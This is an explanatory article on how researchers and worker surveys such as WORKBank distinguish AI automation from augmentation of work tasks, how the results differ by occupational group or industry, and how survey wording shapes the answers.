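# Automation or augmentation: how workers judge what AI will do to their tasks, and how the answers differ by sector

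## What are tasks, sectors, automation and augmentation?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a piece of work in place of a person, which researchers call automation, or help a person who keeps doing the work, which they call augmentation. Researchers increasingly ask workers and AI experts which of the two they want, expect or think possible. They usually ask about single tasks and often compare the results by sector. Answers about legal work, for example, differ from those about the arts or computing. Economists, computer scientists and official statisticians all contribute to this research, but they use its basic terms differently.

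WORKBank, one of the main datasets, comes from *Future of Work with AI Agents* by Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford University. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated a total of 844 tasks from their own lines of work. In addition, 52 AI experts rated the same tasks for what AI systems could do at the time.

### Why researchers moved from occupations to tasks

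Some well-known forecasts about machines and jobs assumed that a machine either could or could not take over a whole occupation. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne took this approach in 2013 and put 47% of US employment at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage objected that people in the same occupation do different mixes of tasks, some of them hard to automate. Once they allowed for that, they classed 9% of jobs as automatable on average across 21 countries, from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. On a World Bank blog, they gave the example of bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, whose occupation Frey and Osborne had given a 98% risk although most of these clerks also deal with people face to face. Most of the gap between 47% and 9% comes from whether a study assesses whole occupations or the tasks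 in individual jobs, a choice that still matters. Both estimates predate large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, so neither is a guide to what AI can do now.

The study of tasks predates both estimates. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, argued that computers replace workers in tasks that follow explicit rules and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. Today's distinction between automation and augmentation comes from that argument. In the working-paper version, Autor and colleagues found that changes in tasks within occupations, which counts of workers by job title don't capture, explained more than half of the shift in demand caused by computerization.

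*Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) states that AI disrupts work "task-by-task, rather than job-by-job", and that this should hold as long as AI is narrow, meaning better suited to some kinds of task than to others. AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out several steps of work, fit this condition less well because they can take over a series of connected tasks. Researchers still use the task as their unit of analysis, partly because a detailed public list of tasks already exists.

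### What a task looks like in O*NET

A task here means one recurring piece of work within an occupation. Most of these studies take their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and what people in them do. In its current release, O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each linked to exactly one occupation. Three examples give an idea of the grain:

- Credit analysts "analyze credit data and financial statements" to work out how risky a loan would be.
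- Cardiologists "answer questions that patients have about their health and well-being."
- Accountants and auditors develop and analyze budgets, "preparing periodic reports that compare budgeted costs to actual costs."

Tasks are bigger than keystrokes and much smaller than jobs. O*NET also lists more general work activities, but these can leave out details that matter. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an influential study led from the AI company OpenAI, gives the example of "execute sales or other financial transactions", an activity that covers both a casino cashier cashing checks for patrons and an online merchant emailing a customer to confirm a delivery. Only the task statements show that the cashier probably has to be there in person.

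O*NET classifies a task as core if its relevance to the occupation is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and as supplemental otherwise. This is a rough guide to which tasks matter in a job, but it doesn't show how much of the week each one takes. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) criticizes the simplest method of describing an occupation by its tasks, which is to weight them all equally, because a few tasks can be far more critical than the others. Researchers face the same problem when they combine tasks to describe a sector.

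The list also has gaps. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out unwritten skills needed for competent work, and that some tasks depend on others. They write that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if splitting an occupation into tasks misrepresents the work. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the list also lacks new tasks that arise because of AI. WORKBank is narrower than O*NET by design. Its makers kept only tasks that a person can do on a computer and performs at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations, and they recruited enough workers for 104 of those occupations. A WORKBank figure for health care workers therefore covers their computer work but not physical tasks such as lifting a patient.

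### Exposure, automation and augmentation

Exposure is the extent to which AI could perform a task or greatly speed it up, whether the result is automation or augmentation. Under the most widely used measure, from Eloundou and colleagues, a task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for it, with no loss of quality. They intended the measure as a proxy for economic impact, "without distinguishing between labor-augmenting or labor-displacing effects." They estimated that, with the models of early 2023, about 15% of US work tasks were exposed using a chatbot alone. Including software that developers could build on top of the model raised the share to between 47% and 56%.

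Researchers must choose how much weight to give that second, larger group. Eloundou and colleagues gave such tasks half weight in their main measure. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built a new index and found that this weight determines whether it counts more or fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do. They also note that exposure is not the same as displacement or adoption, and is not a forecast of wages.

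*Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines automation as AI performing a task from start to finish with little or no human involvement, and augmentation as AI supporting the work while people keep the main responsibility and the authority to decide. These working definitions fit most of the literature.

Suppose the accountant in the list above works in a hospital and writes the budget report every month. If an AI system can cut the work from six hours to two, the task is exposed, which is all an exposure score measures. In an automated version, the system pulls the figures from the ledger, works out which departments have overspent, writes the commentary and sends the report to the managers without anyone in the accounts office opening it. In an augmented version, the system prepares a table of the same figures and a draft. The accountant then asks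 the surgical department why its costs jumped, finds an invoice booked to the wrong month, rewrites two paragraphs and is responsible for the result. The exposure score could be identical in both cases, even though the accountant's daily work would be quite different.

Far more tasks can be exposed to AI than AI can fully automate, so it is misleading to read "exposed" as "automatable." Ranjit and colleagues cite an estimate from the first wave of language-model studies that, counting added software, most tasks were exposed in over 46% of US occupations. By the same estimate, AI could perform only about 1.86% of tasks without human oversight. Both figures describe much weaker models than today's and should not be used as current estimates.

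Real cases often fall between the two versions of the budget report. For example, the accountant might only glance at the finished document before it goes out. Ranjit and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether a clear line between automation and augmentation is possible. Shao and colleagues instead use a five-step Human Agency Scale, which runs from AI working alone to continuous human involvement.

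### Two meanings of "sector"

In this literature, "sector" may refer to either the kind of work people do or the kind of organization that employs them. US statistics have a separate classification for each. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about Industry and Occupation* defines industry as the employer's kind of business and occupation as the work a person does at their job. The North American Industry Classification System (NAICS) sorts employers, and "sector" is its official term for a broad group of industries. The Standard Occupational Classification (SOC) sorts workers, and its 23 broadest standard groups are called major groups.

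WORKBank's "sectors" are groups of occupations, such as arts, design and media. Ranjit and colleagues use the word the same way, and explain in a footnote that they mean O*NET's major groups. *Who Uses AI?* (2026), which compares eleven measures of AI exposure and use, also uses 22 major occupational groups. Surveys of employers usually go by industry, because a company has an industry but employs people in many occupations. Official employment figures often do too. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure of about 5.8 million jobs in US hospitals includes everyone on the payroll, whatever their occupation.

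The two systems classify a hospital accountant differently. The occupational code for accountants and auditors is 13-2011, and its first two digits identify the major group, business and financial operations. By industry, the same person belongs to hospitals, which are part of health care. An old national table on the website of the New Mexico Department of Workforce Solutions shows both classifications, listing accountants under business and financial occupations on a page about hospitals.

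This accountant's situation is common. US accountants and auditors held about 1.6 million jobs in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but only 23% of those jobs were in accounting, tax, bookkeeping and payroll services. Another 8% were in government, and 8% were in finance and insurance. Two surveys could therefore report different results for "finance" and both be correct, because one might cover bank employees of every kind, including receptionists and programmers, while the other covers people who do financial work for any employer.

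Occupational groups also mix different kinds of workers. According to the Census Bureau, the modern SOC groups people who work together regardless of skill level, so doctors are grouped with nurses and health technicians, and supervisors with the workers they supervise. An average for such a group may not describe anyone in it very well. "Occupational group" is the safer term for a grouping by work, and "industry" for a grouping by employer. "Sector" can refer to either, provided it is clear each time which is meant.

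### Five questions that a rating may answer

A number attached to a task can come from quite different questions. Here they are for the hospital accountant's report.

| Question | Asked about the budget report | Typical source of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Could a system write the report, or halve the time it takes? | Ratings by experts or language models, as in Eloundou and colleagues |
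| What do workers want? | If AI could do all of it, would the accountant hand it over? | Workers' ratings of automation desire in WORKBank |
| What do workers think is needed? | How far must the accountant stay involved for the report to come out right? | Workers' answers on the Human Agency Scale |
| What already happens? | Do accountants use AI for such reports now, and for which parts? | Usage logs, or surveys of current use |
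| What do people expect? | Who or what will write the report in five years? | Forecasts by workers, employers or statistical agencies |

An accountant might, without contradicting herself, be glad to hand off a report, believe that it needs someone who knows the departments, and still expect management to automate it. Expectations about tasks also need not match expectations about jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects software to take over some routine accounting tasks, making advisory and analytical work more prominent. It still projects 5% more jobs for accountants and auditors between 2024 and 2034, mainly because of economic growth, globalization and complex tax rules.

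Reports often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, traced how the scores from *GPTs are GPTs* have been used. The scores estimate what a language model of early 2023 could speed up, but later policy work has used them to decide which workers need protection and which regions are at risk. Lund and colleagues want measures of workers' wishes alongside the scores, and argue that exposure alone will overpredict displacement where workers keep control over how they do their jobs. That seems right, but where the employer decides, a worker's reluctance may change little, so a rating of what workers want is not a forecast of displacement either.

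WORKBank separates the questions better than most, but Shao and colleagues sometimes mix them when interpreting the answers. For the Human Agency Scale, workers rate how much collaboration with AI a task would *need*, but Shao and colleagues call the result the level that workers *desire*. They also describe low levels on the scale as a sign of greater potential exposure, although AI can also greatly speed up tasks that need a lot of human involvement.

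Some measures combine actual use of AI with older judgments about what AI can do, and a reader of the results would hardly notice. The AI company Anthropic publishes a score for how much people use its Claude models for each O*NET task. As Mouchel and colleagues explain, a task can score above zero only if it was rated feasible for AI in the 2023 exposure ratings. It also scores higher when people use Claude to automate the task than when they use it for help. Comparing the score with the exposure ratings therefore partly compares the ratings with themselves.

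## Where does the line between automating and augmenting a task fall?

To assess a loan application, a credit analyst at a bank gathers the applicant's accounts and payment history, computes ratios such as debt to income, judges the risk, and writes a memo recommending for or against the loan. Here, the four steps count as parts of the single O*NET task mentioned earlier, analyzing credit data and financial statements. If an AI system gathers the data and computes the ratios without help, while the analyst still judges the risk and writes the memo, a researcher could classify this as automation or augmentation, depending on which of several rules they use.

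### Rules based on what the person does

The Human Agency Scale of Shao and colleagues has these five levels:

- **H1:** The AI agent does the task entirely on its own.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** The agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
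- **H5:** The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues consider tasks at H1 and H2 suitable for automation and those at H3 to H5 for augmentation. They present the scale as a complement to the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars, which start from what the machine does. They don't regard a higher level as better, since different kinds of AI system suit different levels.

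On this scale, automation can still involve a person, because H2 allows some human input. A task belongs at H3 if a person and an agent do it better together than either would alone, but the agent might still be able to finish it alone. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which people working with agents outperformed fully autonomous agents on some tasks that the agents could complete by themselves. An employer content with slightly worse results could still automate such a task, so an H3 rating describes the arrangement that gives the best work, which may not be the one the employer chooses.

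The credit analyst's task is probably at H4, because the system can't reach a recommendation without her. If gathering the data and computing the ratios were rated separately, both would be at H1.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, classifies conversations instead of tasks. The method comes from Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), who distinguish five patterns of interaction in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*

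| Pattern | What the person does | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over the whole task with minimal interaction | Asks for a document in a different format | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Mainly reports what happened when they tried the AI's answer | Passes on each new error message from a program | Automation |
| Task iteration | Refines the AI's output over several turns | Asks for a draft strategy, then for concrete metrics | Augmentation |
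| Learning | Seeks an explanation, not a finished product | Asks how neural networks work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Has the AI check their own work | Asks whether a database query is correct | Augmentation |

A Claude model labels each conversation with the pattern that appears most often, or with none if the choice is unclear. Handa and colleagues checked 150 of these labels by hand and judged 90.7% to be the best choice. The 150 conversations came from users who had sent feedback to Anthropic, and the researchers acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary ones. Anthropic has kept the same five patterns since. Anthropic (2026) reports that 52% of the conversations it studied from November 2025 counted as augmentation and 45% as automation.

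The labels seem to describe conversations fairly accurately, but grouping them into two classes is more doubtful. A programmer who spends an hour trying out fixes and reporting the results is closely involved in the work, yet this is a feedback loop and counts as automation. A single question about neural networks counts as augmentation, even if the person would otherwise have asked a colleague. The data also don't show what people do with an answer after they leave the chat. Someone who requests a memo in one message and then rewrites half of it in a word processor counts as automating the task. Handa and colleagues therefore suggest that the true share of augmentation may be higher than their figures.

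If a credit analyst uploads accounts and asks for a table of ratios, the conversation is directive and counts as automation, even if she spends the rest of the day judging the risk herself. If she later asks Claude to check her finished memo, that is validation and counts as augmentation. If she does both in the same chat, the whole conversation takes the label of the more frequent pattern. The measured balance between automation and augmentation can therefore depend on whether she uses one chat or two.

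### Rules based on time saved and on inventions

The exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues, which don't separate augmentation from automation, come from a rubric with four codes. Raters imagine a worker of average expertise who has access to a language model, and choose one code for each task:

- **E0:** The model cannot cut the time for the task by at least half without a loss of quality.
- **E1:** It can do so through a chatbot alone.
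- **E2:** It can do so only with additional software built on top of it.
- **E3:** It can do so only together with a system that can read and create images.

Eloundou and colleagues combine E3 with E2 in their analysis, and they count quality as equal if the person who receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. They call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and chose it partly because raters would find it easy to interpret. In their own trial labeling, the threshold corresponded closely to whether the AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it, so exposure is closer to automation than the definition alone implies.

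Even so, the same code can cover both automation and augmentation. The examples given to raters include booking a restaurant table and prescribing allergy medication, both coded E2. Software could book the table without anyone's help, but according to the explanation attached to the prescription example, a person must still use their judgment and make the final decision.

The credit analyst's code would depend on how her time divides between the steps. If a simple application takes her five hours, with two spent on gathering data and one on each of the other steps, AI saves three of the five hours, or 60%, by taking over the first two steps, so the task is exposed. The code would probably be E2, since the system needs access to the bank's records. For a complicated borrower, judging the risk might take four hours instead of one. AI would then save three hours out of eight, or 38%, and the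 task would no longer be exposed, even though the AI would be doing the same work.

*New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), a study of eight decades of US inventions, defines automation innovations as technologies that substitute for the labor used in an occupation. It defines augmentation innovations as technologies that improve what the occupation produces, for example its quality or variety, and so may create new demand for workers' expertise.

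To tell automation from augmentation, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation. The first lists the tasks workers perform, taken from an older government catalog called the Dictionary of Occupational Titles. The second lists job titles from a Census Bureau index, which stand for the occupation's outputs. They converted each text into numbers that represent the meanings of its words, calculated how similar the texts were, and kept the closest 15% of matches in each decade. They counted a match with the tasks as automation and a match with the titles as augmentation.

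For example, a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails matches an occupation that includes the title "Technician, fingernail", so it counts as augmentation. A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat matches the tasks of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, so it counts as automation. Neither example involves a person sharing a task with a machine. Augmentation here concerns demand for an occupation's output, which is very different from its meaning on the Human Agency Scale.

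A patent can also fall into both classes. Autor and colleagues found one for storing confidential information that augments the work of computer systems analysts and automates that of billing clerks. Occupations more exposed to one kind of patent also tend to be more exposed to the other, with a correlation of 0.74 for 1980 to 2018. Autor and colleagues expected a positive correlation because many technologies have both automating and augmenting components, but they concede that it may partly reflect the limits of their method. But they also find that the two kinds of patent are associated with opposite changes in employment, so the measure seems to pick up a real difference.

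A patent for software that gathers accounts and computes ratios would describe much of what credit analysts do. The patent would probably count as automation of their work, no matter how they divided that work with the software.

### How finely researchers divide the work

The same change at the bank can thus receive quite different labels:

| Rule | What researchers classify | What counts as augmentation | Result when AI gathers the data and computes the ratios |
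|---|---|---|---|
| Human Agency Scale (Shao and colleagues) | A task | Levels H3 to H5 | Augmentation, probably H4 |
| Economic Index (Handa and colleagues) | A conversation | Task iteration, learning and validation | Automation, if the analyst simply requests the ratios |
| Exposure rubric (Eloundou and colleagues) | A task | No separate category | Exposed if AI saves at least half of the time |
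| Patent measure (Autor and colleagues) | A link between a patent and an occupation | Similarity to the occupation's outputs | Probably automation for credit analysts |

Even under a single rule, the answer depends on how large a piece of work is being classified. AI has automated two of the analyst's four steps and, by doing so, has augmented the task as a whole. Both descriptions are correct. A researcher could also divide the steps further. Judging the risk might include looking up how often similar firms default, which AI could do alone, and deciding whether to believe the owner's explanation for a bad year. An AI system that did all four steps would automate the task but could augment the analyst's job if she had other work to do. Handa and colleagues similarly note that automating a simple task can enhance what people can do within a larger piece of work that they direct.

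Most O*NET tasks contain several subtasks. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) counts an average of 3.81 per task across the database. Eloundou and colleagues also acknowledge that some parts of a task may be easier to automate than others.

How broadly tasks are described affects comparisons between sectors. If O*NET describes legal work in broad statements and clerical work in narrow ones, the legal tasks are more likely to include a step that needs a person. They will then look more suitable for augmentation, even if AI could do the same share of the work in both groups. In WORKBank, Shao and colleagues deliberately focused on complex tasks with several steps. That suits a study of AI agents, but it probably also moves ratings toward the middle and upper levels of the scale. A study that rated each step separately could find more automation,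 even if what AI can do and what workers want were the same.

### Whose work does AI augment?

Technology that replaces one worker's skill can also help someone who never had that skill. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) make this argument in *The Turing Transformation* using the example of London's taxi drivers, most of whom studied for three or four years to memorize the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and drivers' wages fell, but the same maps allowed people without the training to drive passengers for a living. The US had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and Agrawal and colleagues write that more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber alone.

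They support the argument with a simple economic model. In the model, a firm needs equal amounts of two tasks. Task 1 requires a rare skill, while anyone can do task 2. Before AI, firms hire only skilled workers, who do both tasks, because dividing the tasks between people lowers productivity. If AI takes over task 1, firms can hire anyone to do task 2.

Let α be the number of available workers per skilled worker, β the share of output lost by dividing the tasks, and c the cost of AI per unit of output. Set the total output of the skilled workers before AI to 1, so their wages can be at most 1. Firms adopt AI if 2α(1 − β)(1 − c) is greater than 1, and total wages then rise to that amount.

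As a made-up example, suppose one in three workers is skilled, dividing the tasks reduces output by 40%, and AI costs a third of output. Total wages are then 2 × 3 × 0.6 × 2/3 = 2.4, or 0.8 for each of the three workers. Unskilled workers who could earn 0.6 elsewhere are better off, while a skilled worker who used to earn 1 is worse off. If all available workers were skilled, α would be 1 and the formula would give only 0.8, so adopting AI could lower wages without helping anyone else.

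The favorable result depends on generous assumptions. With these numbers, the industry sells 3.6 times as much as before at the same price, and workers receive the entire gain. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the owners of AI might have enough market power to keep that gain. They call their argument plausible and leave open whether such cases will be typical. Still, the example shows that automating a task needn't be bad for workers as a group. Agrawal and colleagues add that computers and the internet, which many people regard as augmenting technologies, increased inequality because they mostly helped people who were already well paid.

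Surveys in which workers rate only their own tasks, such as WORKBank, are likely to miss this effect on other people. A survey of taxi drivers about automated navigation, taken before digital maps, would have left out the people who later became drivers because of it. At the bank, if AI could judge credit risk, branch employees without an analyst's training might be able to prepare recommendations. The analyst would reasonably call this automation, though the branch employees could reasonably call it help.

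Automation and augmentation can also be hard to separate within a single organization. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, respond to three business books that advise companies to prioritize augmentation. They argue that in management the two depend on each other over time and across an organization, and that too much emphasis on either can set off self-reinforcing cycles that harm organizations and society. For example, if the bank's analysts spend a year correcting an AI system's risk judgments, developers can use those corrections to train a system that needs fewer of them. A survey during that year would find augmentation, even though the analysts' work was making automation easier.

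### Control and expertise

Economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of WORKBank, argues that the distinction matters because AI that automates human labor instead of augmenting it risks concentrating wealth and power (Brynjolfsson, 2022). People without power could then be stuck with no way to improve their situation. He calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. He wants researchers to replace that test with benchmarks that encourage AI systems to do things people could not do alone.

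Agrawal and colleagues, writing partly in reply to Brynjolfsson, doubt that developers can avoid the trap by aiming for augmentation. AI that imitates a rare skill may help many people, as in the taxi example. But Brynjolfsson's worry is strongest in the case they leave open, where the owners of AI keep the gains. Their model explains how automation might spread opportunities to more workers, but not how those workers would keep any bargaining power once employers could do without them too.

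None of the four rules measures who is in control. On the Human Agency Scale, a clerk who feeds documents into a system all day might be at H5 despite deciding nothing. A manager who spends two minutes approving or rejecting the system's recommendation might be at H2 and still have full authority over the result. Ranjit and colleagues' definition depends on who is responsible and who decides, so the manager's case would count as augmentation. Researchers interested in control should therefore ask about it directly instead of inferring it from the amount of human involvement.

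Which part of a task AI takes over also matters because the parts can require different levels of expertise. According to Li and colleagues' review of earlier research, David Autor and Neil Thompson argued in 2025 that when automation removes the less expert parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise on average, which tends to raise wages but reduce employment. They argued that removing the expert parts has the opposite effect.

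If AI gathers the data and computes the ratios, the credit analyst is left with the steps that need the most training. Her work may become better paid, and fewer people will be qualified to do it. If AI judges the risk and she does the other steps, the bank could hire people with less training and pay them less. A person and an AI system share the task in both cases, so a researcher could call both augmentation. The analyst would have good reason to welcome the first and fear the second, but a survey that records only how much collaboration a task needs would not distinguish between them.

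### When is partial automation cheaper?

How much of a task AI does also depends on costs. Li and colleagues model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for in order to minimize its total costs. The firm can automate the whole task, automate part of it and leave the rest to people, or use no AI.

AI systems improve predictably with more training data, larger models and more computation, but each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last. Li and colleagues estimated these costs from experiments with fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose.

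A more accurate system leaves people with less uncertainty to resolve. Li and colleagues treat a task as a set of decisions between categories and measure the remaining uncertainty as entropy. For example, narrowing a choice from eight equally likely categories to two reduces the entropy from three bits to one. People take longer over more uncertain decisions, so the fall in entropy gives an estimate of the working time saved.

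A firm should pay for more accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labor it saves. Suppose the bank can raise the accuracy of an automated risk check from 90% to 95% for $10,000 a year, which saves $15,000 of analysts' time. Going from 95% to 99% would cost $60,000 and save another $12,000. The bank stops at 95% and keeps its analysts to handle the remaining uncertainty, even if 99% would be good enough for full automation. In the model, full automation is worthwhile only if each improvement up to the accuracy the task requires saves at least as much as it costs. If the fixed cost of developing the system is more than the firm could ever save, the firm doesn't automate anything.

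Li and colleagues applied the model to computer vision, AI that interprets images. They identified 420 suitable tasks in 263 occupations, surveyed 3,778 workers and other experts about the accuracy the tasks require, and used the language model GPT-4o to divide each task into visual subtasks. They found that it would be cost-effective for individual firms to automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for these tasks. Most of the savings came from partial automation. It made economic sense to replace more of the human work in simple tasks with few subtasks than in complex ones. Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest long-run arrangement, not just a stage on the way to full automation.

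That conclusion is weaker when many firms share the same system. Sharing spreads the development costs over far more users, which makes many more tasks worth automating and favors more accurate systems. In this version of the model, firms that adopt AI typically automate all but a small part of a task. This version is probably the better guide to office work such as credit analysis, because companies usually buy access to language models as a shared service. Li and colleagues expect the same cost pattern to hold for language models, but their estimates cover only computer vision.

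"Partial automation" in this model also differs from augmentation on the Human Agency Scale. If the bank's system decided nearly every application and an analyst handled only the few difficult ones, Li and colleagues would call the task partially automated. On Shao and colleagues' scale, it would probably be at H2, which counts as automation.

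## How do surveys ask workers about automation and augmentation?

Most of WORKBank's data on workers comes from two questions about how much they want AI to do a task and how involved they would have to stay. Before workers answer, a language model screens the list of tasks, and the workers describe their jobs aloud and consider whether they could lose them to AI. These steps can affect their answers, as can the labels on the two scales.

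### The WORKBank survey, step by step

Shao and colleagues began with the 18,796 task statements in an earlier release of O*NET. To find computer work, they gave the language model GPT-4o each occupation's title and asked for a yes or no answer to "Does this job mainly involve using computers?" They also used GPT-4o to classify whether a worker could finish each task on a computer. Shao and colleagues then dropped tasks that workers do less than once a month and tasks that O*NET had not classified as core or supplemental.

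A job title is weak evidence for such a judgment. The occupations that passed include precision agriculture technicians and public safety telecommunicators, who handle emergency calls. One of the remaining tasks is telling people when to appear in court, which a clerk might do by email or in person.

Shao and colleagues recruited 1,060 workers through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, 184 through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. The Prolific participants had to be employed US nationals who spoke fluent English and used a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. They could choose only occupations in the industry listed on their Prolific profile. In total, the 1,678 participants gave 7,016 task ratings, about four each. These totals include occupations that Shao and colleagues later removed because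 they had fewer than ten participants.

The survey opens with a short spoken interview. Workers describe their job, usual tasks, software and how they carry out the three tasks that take the most time. They can correct the transcript as they go. Shao and colleagues chose speech because it is faster than typing and helps workers think about their real work before they rate anything. The fifth and last question is "How do you envision using AI in your daily work?", so all workers, including those who had never considered using AI, have just imagined uses for it when they begin rating.

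Workers next answer a familiarity question, "Have you done this task before?", and skip the task if they answer no. This check is easy to pass, since an accountant who prepared a single budget eight years ago would qualify. Workers also state whether they are a novice, average or an expert at the task, how much of their time it takes and how close it is to their core skills, so a researcher could apply a stricter test to the same data.

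The remaining questions on each task come in this order:

1. If AI could do the task completely, how worried would the worker be about losing their job?
2. "Without thinking about salary, how much do you enjoy doing this task?"
3. How much does the worker want AI to do it? Anyone who answers 3 or higher also selects reasons.
4. How much does the task involve physical action, uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, expertise, and communication or empathy?
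5. How much collaboration between the worker and AI would the task need? Anyone who answers 3 or higher again selects reasons.

The survey ends with questions about the worker's background, including income, zip code, politics and attitudes to AI.

### What does the desire question measure?

The automation desire score comes from the third question. Workers imagine an AI system that "can do this task for you completely" and rate how much they want it to do so. The ratings are "Not at all" (1), "Slightly" (2), "Moderately" (3), "A lot" (4) and "Entirely" (5).

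The premise is meant to set aside what AI can do today. A hospital accountant who thinks current systems would do her budget report badly can still choose 5, because she only has to imagine a system that would do it well. Researchers can then compare workers' wishes with experts' ratings of AI's capability.

The separation is probably incomplete, because a worker who distrusts AI may imagine a system that does the whole task and gets it wrong. Among workers who voiced concerns in the spoken interviews, the most common concern was whether AI is accurate and reliable, and some of them probably still had it in mind when they answered the question a few minutes later. The question also doesn't specify what happens to the worker afterwards. A worker may feel differently about handing over a report if it means a free afternoon than if it means a second report to write or a smaller department.

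The labels are also ambiguous, because "Slightly" and "A lot" describe the strength of a wish, whereas "Entirely" sounds more like a share of the task. An accountant who strongly wants AI to do exactly half of a report might choose "Moderately," and so might a colleague who would mildly like AI to do all of it.

Shao and colleagues count workers' attitude to automating a task as positive if the average rating is above 3, the midpoint of the scale. On this scale, the midpoint means a moderate desire for automation, rather than neutrality as it would on a scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support," and no answer expresses opposition beyond the absence of desire. The cutoff is therefore a choice, and it has a large effect on the headline result. In WORKBank, 46.1% of tasks average above 3, but only 7.1% average 4 or more, and 93.8% average above 2. A researcher could use the same data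 to report that workers rarely want automation, or that they want it more than slightly for nearly every task.

Averages can also hide disagreement. If five accountants answer "Entirely" and five answer "Not at all," the task averages 3.0 and doesn't count as positive. Ten accountants who all answer "Moderately" produce the same 3.0.

Shao and colleagues treat the midpoint somewhat inconsistently. They ask everyone who answers 3 ("Moderately") or higher to select reasons from a list, and they describe these as reasons for pro-automation responses. Yet a task that every worker rated 3 would not count as positive. All six options on the list, such as freeing up time, tedium and stress, are reasons to automate. Workers who answer 1 or 2 get no such list, so WORKBank's evidence on why workers refuse automation comes mainly from the spoken interviews and the ratings of worry and enjoyment.

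### Is human involvement needed or wanted?

For the Human Agency Scale, workers imagine an AI system assisting with the task and rate "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to complete it effectively. The answers run from "No Collaboration Needed" (H1) through "Limited," "Moderate" and "Considerable" to "Essential Collaboration Needed" (H5).

This wording is about what the task requires, so the answers don't reliably show what workers want. WORKBank would record a low level for an accountant who believes AI could write a report alone, even if she wants to stay involved because the report is how she keeps in touch with the departments. Shao and colleagues nevertheless report the answers as desires, and write on the project's website that workers in many occupations "prefer" a balanced partnership with AI.

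*Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) put both WORKBank questions to 202 US workers, who rated 171 tasks. It treats answers to the second question as the human agency a task *requires*, and as a sign of whether workers think it feasible to delegate the task to AI. This interpretation fits the question's wording much better.

Workers' wishes can influence how much collaboration they think a task needs. Ghia and colleagues found that the more pointless a task seemed to workers, the more they wanted AI to do it and the less collaboration they thought it needed. Pointless tasks may really be simpler, or people who want to be rid of a task may persuade themselves that it can be done without them. WORKBank's own list of reasons why a task needs collaboration mixes wishes with needs, since one option is that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which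 I would like to control."

Two features of the survey probably push these ratings upward. The question describes AI as assisting, which already suggests that a person is doing the work. Just before answering it, workers also rate the task on physical action, high stakes, expertise and empathy, which are all reasons to keep a person involved. They get no similar reminder of features that favor a machine, such as repetition or the need for speed. Shao and colleagues took the four features from earlier research on automation and included them to make the ratings more thoughtful. They may well do so, but they also make workers less neutral about whether the task needs them.

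A different misreading would lower ratings. A worker who thinks AI has no role in a task might choose "No Collaboration Needed" to mean that she can do it alone, but WORKBank would record that AI can do it alone. The survey displays references to the five levels beside the question, which should prevent most such mistakes.

The middle answer is ambiguous here too. H3 is defined as an equal partnership, but the label workers see is only "Moderate Collaboration Needed," which is also an easy choice for anyone who isn't sure. So although H3 is the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations, this is weaker evidence that workers want a partnership than it appears.

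### How other surveys word the question

Other researchers ask what AI can do or already does. For its Economic Index Survey, launched in April 2026, Anthropic invites a new random sample of Claude users each month and questions them through Anthropic Interviewer, its automated interviewing tool (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic asks users what share of their work tasks AI could do "entirely on its own today," and what share they expect it to be able to do in 12 months. Respondents choose one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all."

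If a survey asks what share of a worker's tasks AI can fully automate, a credit analyst who gets a lot of help from AI on every task but has to finish each one herself should answer "almost none." She also has to decide whether "share of tasks" means a share of the tasks on her list or a share of her working time.

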